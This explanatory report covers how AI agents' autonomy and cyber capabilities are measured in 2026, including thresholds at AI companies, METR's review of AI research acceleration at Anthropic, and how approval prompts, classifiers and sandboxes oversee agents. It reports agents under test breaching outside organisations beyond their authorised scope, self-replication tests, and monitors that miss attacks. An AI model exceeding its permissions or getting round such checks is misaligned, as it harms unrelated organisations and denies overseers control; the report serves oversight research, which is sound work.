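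A finding that AI models fail at a task can quickly become outdated. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, runs them on a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), AISI reports that GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 with the same budget. The best single run reached step 22. Raising the budget tenfold improved results by up to 59%, so tests with the smaller budget underestimated what the models could do.

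Weeks later, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. Those three successes show that the model can complete the sequence, and the seven failures lower the estimate of how often it would. But the simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could do the same to a well-defended company.

AISI has also tested self-replication, a model's ability to make working copies of itself without permission. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the success rate on these tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The tests cover simplified parts of the process under controlled conditions, so a model that often passes them may still be unable to carry out the whole process in the real world.

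### The companies' thresholds

No company has a single threshold for autonomy. The closest thresholds cover AI that does AI research and, at OpenAI, cyberattacks without human help. The OpenAI entries below come from its April 2025 framework, and the Google DeepMind entries come from its September 2025 framework.

| Developer and threshold | Level of ability |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI research | AI doubles the pace of progress, so two years' worth takes one |
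| OpenAI, self-improvement, High | As much help as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Serious attacks on many well-defended systems without human help |
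| Google DeepMind, research acceleration | AI has made progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
| Google DeepMind, research automation | AI can replace any Google team that works on improving AI algorithms, at a similar cost |

Anthropic's threshold is much lower than OpenAI's Critical threshold, which requires a fivefold speed-up (the same progress in a fifth of the time). A company whose research had become three times as fast would be well past Anthropic's threshold but far short of OpenAI's.

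Crossing a threshold based on pace is also slow to detect, because a change in pace becomes visible only after several models have come out. By then, the faster research has been under way for months. Thresholds based on ability could give an earlier warning, but they are harder to define. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI never says what would make a research scientist "superhuman", given that models already exceed people at some narrow tasks.

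OpenAI's High threshold is easier to apply. In the small staff poll described earlier, researchers answered almost the same question as the threshold poses, and 27 of 28 preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. Their answers suggest that the model meets the threshold for them, though the quick poll recorded their preferences and did not measure their output.

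OpenAI sets formal thresholds only for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible, The Decoder reports. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that the revised framework puts the ability to hide capabilities, evade safeguards, self-replicate or prevent a shutdown into separate "research" categories. These have no thresholds that trigger safeguards, although several of them directly affect whether an agent stays under control.

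Thresholds also differ in what they trigger. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company won't deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model that reaches the Critical threshold, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. But the essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework didn't specify the Critical safeguards in 2025.

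In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, and in September it classified the model as Critical. "Cannot rule out" is a sensible standard when a model's failure on a test is weak evidence that it lacks a capability, because the standard puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model is safe. Google DeepMind's November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro found that the model had reached none of the company's critical levels, but this is poor evidence about the newer Gemini 4 models.

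### What outside evaluators can see

Companies judge for themselves whether their models have reached a threshold, and they have a commercial interest in the answer. Outside evaluators can check that judgement, but coverage is uneven. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI used outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and deliberate underperformance, but none for self-improvement, according to *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*.

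A review of a company's written argument can improve it. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no" in its February 2026 risk report. METR also thought the survey was too small and too coarse to provide much evidence about risk. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR took account of corrections Anthropic planned to make and no longer objected to how the company presented the evidence.

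Reviewers sometimes see evidence that a company withholds from the public. METR (2026) read an unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 for a review published in March 2026. In late 2025, METR (2025) had set out a plan to assess whole companies instead of single models. This makes sense for AI research, because the risk there comes from everything a company's agents do together, including agents built on models it never releases.

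### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR conducted such an assessment at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published it on 5 November. According to thezvi, METR received test scores for unreleased models, figures on training methods and computing power, staffing data, internal surveys and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information as too sensitive. METR takes no payment for such work and is funded by donations, although AI companies give it free access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

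Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true rate were as low as 1.3 times the earlier one or as high as 3 times.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table shows how the estimated speed-up changes with the method.

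| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, including unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | 1.7 |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including other companies' models | 1.4 |
| Allowing for a one-off jump from a larger training run | 1.4 |

The third and fourth figures come from *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The last is an objection by Toby Ord, relayed by 80,000 Hours. Ord argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a single jump in ability that shouldn't count as a lasting change of pace. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR relied mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic redacted. He may be right, but outsiders can't test his reply without that evidence.

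The index also favours tasks that software can check, so progress on vaguer work may have been slower. And Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the current acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI in research. The timing is consistent with this, since the pace picked up around October 2025, when Claude became good enough to write code alone for hours. But METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, which weakens the evidence from timing.

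Staff estimates are even weaker evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal Slack polls, employees who used the best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these answers very little weight, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). People answered with little effort, and one person's gain on one kind of work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor.

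METR found no highly significant contributions by AI working fully autonomously to the most important stages of training, though it saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. A company can therefore double its pace while its agents still depend on people for the most important decisions. METR also saw no major bottleneck that would stop further acceleration within 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times and wasn't confident.

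Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's assessment. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether the findings depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

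Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. The argument has some merit, because competitors could use a list of what speeds up AI research. But a second reviewer could still examine the full evidence under the same confidentiality terms, which would at least test whether another group interprets it the same way.

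### Has Anthropic reached its threshold?

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its speed. It was less confident of this than before, partly because its models were reaching the top of its task-based tests (Benzinga, 2026).

The private version was more equivocal. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is very small compared with a range of 1.3 to 3, so "less than two" misled readers about how far the estimate was from the threshold.

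In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The threshold is meant as an early warning, so models can cross it while the risk is still low.

Part of the disagreement may come from different baselines. Anthropic's August statement compared its research with the same research done without AI, while METR's headline figure compares it with the past. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the pace without AI would be about 1.18 times the old one. AI would then have made research about 1.6 times as fast (1.9 ÷ 1.18), which is less than double. This calculation isn't conclusive, because METR considered the interviews and surveys consistent with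 AI alone doubling the pace. But a company could use the same data to announce or deny that it had crossed the threshold, depending on which baseline it chose.

Anthropic then changed its position within days. On 2 November, in documents for its stock market listing, it warned that it might soon meet the threshold. On 10 November it declared the threshold met, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that in its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. The statements are compatible, since one concerns a single released model and the other the company's research as a whole. But someone who read only the safety report would have missed the company-wide finding, which is the more important one.

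Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026) makes clear that the declaration doesn't mean Anthropic has a system that can improve itself without people. Anthropic had planned that, by the time it reached the threshold, it would have security strong enough to resist the best-resourced hackers and would monitor all activity in its AI development. In its filing, Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications. McCandlish had promised a report within weeks on where the company stands and what new safety measures it will take.

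### Agents that left their authorised scope

These thresholds all concern what a model can do. In 2026, agents under test at several companies acted on real systems outside their authorised scope, meaning the systems and data they were allowed to access and the actions they were allowed to take. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests that Anthropic had misconfigured. These incidents affected organisations unrelated to the agents' tasks, unlike the accidental deletions described earlier.

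Experts disagreed about whether the Hugging Face incident meant that OpenAI had crossed its Critical threshold. Fortune (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who argued that if the threshold hadn't been crossed, OpenAI needed to explain much better how it works. Another view was that Critical might require a more severe kind of attack. This debate was about the agents' capabilities, but it mattered more to the company they attacked that they had acted without permission.

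The incidents also showed that harm can happen during testing, before any decision about release. OpenAI was treating its newest model as High, a level at which its framework focuses on deployment. Strong elicitation adds to the danger during testing, because evaluators may remove a model's refusals and give it a large budget and powerful tools. They need to secure the test environment for abilities the model might have, before they know what those abilities are.

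OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident and Astra's possible Critical rating as reasons to strengthen monitoring and containment at every stage of training. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This is a problem with the model's behaviour that a capability threshold alone would not have captured.

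An assessment has to measure both how often an agent exceeds its permissions and what it could do when it does. Suppose two models are equally able to break into a computer system, but one exceeds its permissions in one run in 100 and the other in one run in 100,000. They would get the same result on a capability test, but over a million runs the first would exceed its permissions about 10,000 times and the second about ten times.

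To test whether an agent respects its permissions, evaluators can give it a harmless task that it can't finish within them and record whether it stops, asks or goes ahead anyway. They need to inspect every action, because the final result may look correct even if the agent exceeded its permissions. They also have to state the permissions clearly, or they can't tell an agent that ignored a limit from one that misunderstood it.

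A test in which an agent stays within its permissions is harder to interpret than one in which it exceeds them, for the same reason that failing a capability test is weak evidence that an agent lacks the capability. An agent that stays within its permissions in 300 test runs could still exceed them in up to 1% of real runs, and more if it behaves better when it recognises a test. Evaluators also need to report how many ordinary tasks the agent completes, since an agent that refuses all work would never exceed its permissions.

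## When is it justified to let an agent work unsupervised?

Whether to let an agent work unsupervised depends on how long it takes to check the agent's work, how many failures the check misses and how much harm each missed failure does. An agent can therefore be too dangerous to leave alone even if it nearly always succeeds, and some agents that fail more than half the time can still save their users work.

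### The arithmetic of delegation

Suppose a person needs h minutes to do a task, checking the agent's attempt takes c minutes, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If the person catches every failure and then does the task by hand, the expected human time is:

c + (1 − p)h

In OpenAI's records, agents succeeded without help on 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours. Suppose a person spends 45 minutes checking the agent's work on a three-hour task, then does the task themselves if the agent failed. The expected time is 45 + 0.54 × 180 = 142 minutes, so delegating saves 38 minutes on average, even though the agent fails 54% of the time.

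If a tenth of the failures go unnoticed, and each adds 900 minutes on top of redoing the task, the total rises by 0.54 × 0.1 × 900 = 49 minutes to 191, which is longer than doing the task by hand. The two options would take the same time if each unnoticed failure added 700 minutes (37.8 ÷ 0.054).

The table compares three ways of checking when a missed failure is cheap and when it is expensive.

| Checking | Expected time if a missed failure costs 60 minutes | Expected time if it costs 900 minutes |
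|---|---|---|
| Catches every failure | 142 minutes | 142 minutes |
| Misses a tenth of failures | 145 minutes | 191 minutes |
| No checking | 130 minutes | 583 minutes |

Skipping the check is the quickest option when failures lose people little time. If the check misses a tenth of failures, skipping it is quicker as long as each missed failure loses them less than about 93 minutes. If the agent succeeded 90% of the time, that threshold would be 500 minutes. A better agent therefore lets people leave more work unchecked, but only where failures are not too severe.

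Faster checking also helps. Halving the checking time saves as much as raising the success rate from 46% to 58.5%. Reliable confidence ratings would help too, because a person could then check only the doubtful results.

The formula is too pessimistic if a failed attempt is nearly right and takes ten minutes to fix. But a failure that wastes 900 hours would cancel the 38-minute saving if it happened more than once in about 1,430 tasks.

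### When a person becomes cheaper

The calculation leaves out the cost of running the agent. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost. On a three-hour task, that equals the pay for about five minutes of the person's time. Running costs matter more for open-ended work, such as making a program faster, because an agent can keep spending money after it has stopped making progress.

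In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure for such work called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent achieves the same improvement as a person would with the same money. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. According to METR, this is because agents can find only certain kinds of improvement and soon run out of them, which is also why running the agent twice doesn't double the gain.

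METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. Two of the most active contributors told METR that they had spent about 140 hours on six improvements, which gave a total speedup of 9.8%. METR combined this with an AI model's estimates for other improvements and estimated that each 1% speedup took roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

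Six models then tried to improve a version from March 2026, with up to $10,000 each for model use and computing. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but METR found none when it re-ran their solutions, so their horizons were $0. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5%. By METR's estimate of human costs, people would have achieved the same speedup for about $3,750, so an agent that used its whole $10,000 to get there would cost more than twice as much.

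These figures are rough. If a 1% speedup costs $1,000 in human labour, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most agent runs, and METR thinks its harness used them inefficiently. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup, partly because other changes were too closely fitted to the contest's target. METR also tested agents only on their own, although a person and an agent working together might do better than either alone. The test left out newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

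The best time to stop an agent is before its expenditure horizon. Once an extra dollar spent on the agent brings less improvement than one spent on a person, the person should take over.

### How much testing a claim of reliability needs

If an agent fails with probability f on each run, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. With f = 1%, this chance falls to 5% after about 300 runs, so 300 runs without a failure support a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000. If one run fails, it takes about 470 runs in total to support a rate below 1%. For the 900-hour failure described above, it would take about 4,300 runs without a failure to show that delegation saves time.

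Someone also has to check the results. If each run takes 45 minutes to check, 300 runs take 225 hours and 3,000 take 2,250 hours, more than a working year.

These numbers hold only if the test tasks resemble the real ones and the runs are independent. Both conditions usually fail for agents. Real users write vaguer requests than test designers do, websites change, and attackers plant instructions in pages that an agent reads. Pan and colleagues use the term "operational envelope" for the users, inputs, tools and conditions that a reliability claim covers. Results from inside the envelope provide little evidence about how an agent will behave outside it.

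Runs aren't independent when they share a cause of failure. Ten attempts at each of 30 tasks make 300 runs, but they reveal much less about how an agent will do on a new task than one attempt at each of 300 tasks would. One change to a website can also make hundreds of runs fail on the same day.

Pan and colleagues analyzed 479 occasions when self-driving cars being tested in California left autonomous mode. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would have if the events were independent, and Pony AI's three times as much. Waymo's rate seemed to be falling slightly, but once the researchers allowed for the extra variation, they couldn't distinguish the trend from zero. If an agent's failures clustered as strongly as Pony AI's, 300 runs without a failure would provide about as much information as 100 independent ones, so they would support a failure rate below 3% rather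 than below 1%.

Staged deployment reduces the mismatch between test tasks and real ones by collecting evidence from real work. A company might begin by having its expense agent draft claims for a clerk to check and file. It could then let the agent file small claims alone while the clerk observes, and raise the limit as the agent's record grows. This limits how much the company could lose at each stage.

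Monitoring has to count the agent's tasks as well as its failures, since three failures in 100 tasks are much worse than three in 10,000. Pan and colleagues also recommend tracking how many serious failures the monitors miss, how often they raise false alarms and how long it takes to contain a fault. People also need to keep checking a random sample of tasks, because unnoticed failures are never recorded. Sampling is a slow way to find rare failures, since with a 5% sample the agent has to complete 60,000 tasks before people have checked 3,000.

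Staging is a bad way to find out how often an agent causes a disaster, because the company would have to run the agent thousands of times while a disaster was still possible. It is safer to remove the agent's ability to cause one.

### Does human approval catch mistakes?

Many agents ask a person to approve each risky action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most of the requested actions are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

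In an experiment, Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers a clearly dangerous command in one permission prompt partway through a coding session. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is strong evidence that testers were approving prompts by habit.

A classifier that automatically checks each action blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 937 in total, including 800 that testers approved. Putting every command through both checks would have blocked only six more. Testers caught about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 13.6% of all commands, so the two safeguards tended to miss the same ones.

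Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, because it was making the automatic check the default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, and developers may take more care with their own code. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the experiment. It still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

People also miss errors when they review finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a hidden defect. The code passed the automatic checks, but the researchers had told participants that these covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

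If the reviewer in the earlier example missed 61% of failures, as these participants did, the break-even loss from a missed failure would fall from 700 minutes to about 116. Real reviewers would probably do better, because many of an agent's failures are obvious and the researchers chose these defects to be hard to see. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

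Seeing the agent fail visibly made people more alert, but not for long. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when a task without a defect came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a long run of good results makes the next bad one easier to miss.

Weak user review of agents' actions is partly due to how approval prompts are designed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weak review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds of them per session. In 31, the prompt didn't explain what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script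 contains.

Longer explanations don't necessarily help people oversee an agent. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but important errors when a computer-use agent displayed its steps in detail. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports that users are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before making their own.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject some plans because of taste rather than errors, but the rejections show that they are at least considering the plans.

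### Lowering the risk without a better agent

A company can make an agent's violations rarer or less severe without improving its success rate.

**Reversible actions** reduce the severity of failures. An agent can save an email as a draft, move a file to a recycling folder or queue a payment that a person can cancel until the next morning. In the delegation example, if reversibility cut the time lost to a missed failure from 900 minutes to 60, leaving the work unchecked would change from the worst option to the best. This doesn't work for leaked data, because nobody can undo a leak.

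**Narrow permissions** limit what any failure can affect. An expense agent that can only read one folder and create claims can't delete a colleague's files, even if it badly misunderstands a request. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automatic check stopped it, but the check would not have been needed if the agent had lacked the power to assign that role. However, narrow permissions take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

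**Requiring approval only for high-stakes actions** saves people's attention for decisions that matter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. Teaching slides from UT Austin recommend that the agent first prepare the exact action, including its targets and values. A person approves that version, and software checks that it hasn't changed before carrying it out. This prevents a vague approval such as "fix the grades and notify everyone" from authorizing whatever the agent decides to do.

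**Automatic checks** can examine every action and, unlike human reviewers, don't tire. Some are simple rules, such as blocking any payment above a set amount. Pan and colleagues argue that these checks must run outside the agent, where it can't disable or alter them. Checks that use a model are more flexible but less certain. In tests with synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, Anthropic's classifier missed 12% of them before improvements and 7% afterwards.

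**Stopping rules** prevent an agent from making a bad situation worse. They can limit its time, its spending or the number of times it repeats an action. When Claude Code's automatic check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking a person.

### What standards bodies recommend

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned in August 2026 that people who receive frequent approval requests may start approving them by reflex. According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, NIST compared this to the fatigue caused by repeated login confirmations. One alternative it described is a "flight plan", in which a person approves a range of actions in advance and the system stops the agent if it goes outside that range.

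In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling incidents in which agents act outside their instructions. It recommends giving agents only the access they need, restricting their network connections to an approved list, stating the limits of each task clearly and building ways to shut agents down quickly. It also advises organisations to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses in their controls. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the practices also call for a structured risk assessment before deployment. The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but the practices may also apply to companies that use such agents.

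NIST followed with ten principles for managing agents' identities, which apply more directly to ordinary businesses. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* explains that each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, instead of borrowing an employee's login. The agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, people should be involved when more is at stake, and the system should keep a record that the agent can't alter. Organisations apply the principles more or less strictly depending on how risky their agents' work is. NIST acknowledges that current technology and standards don't fully meet all ten, and it hasn't yet published its detailed practice guide.
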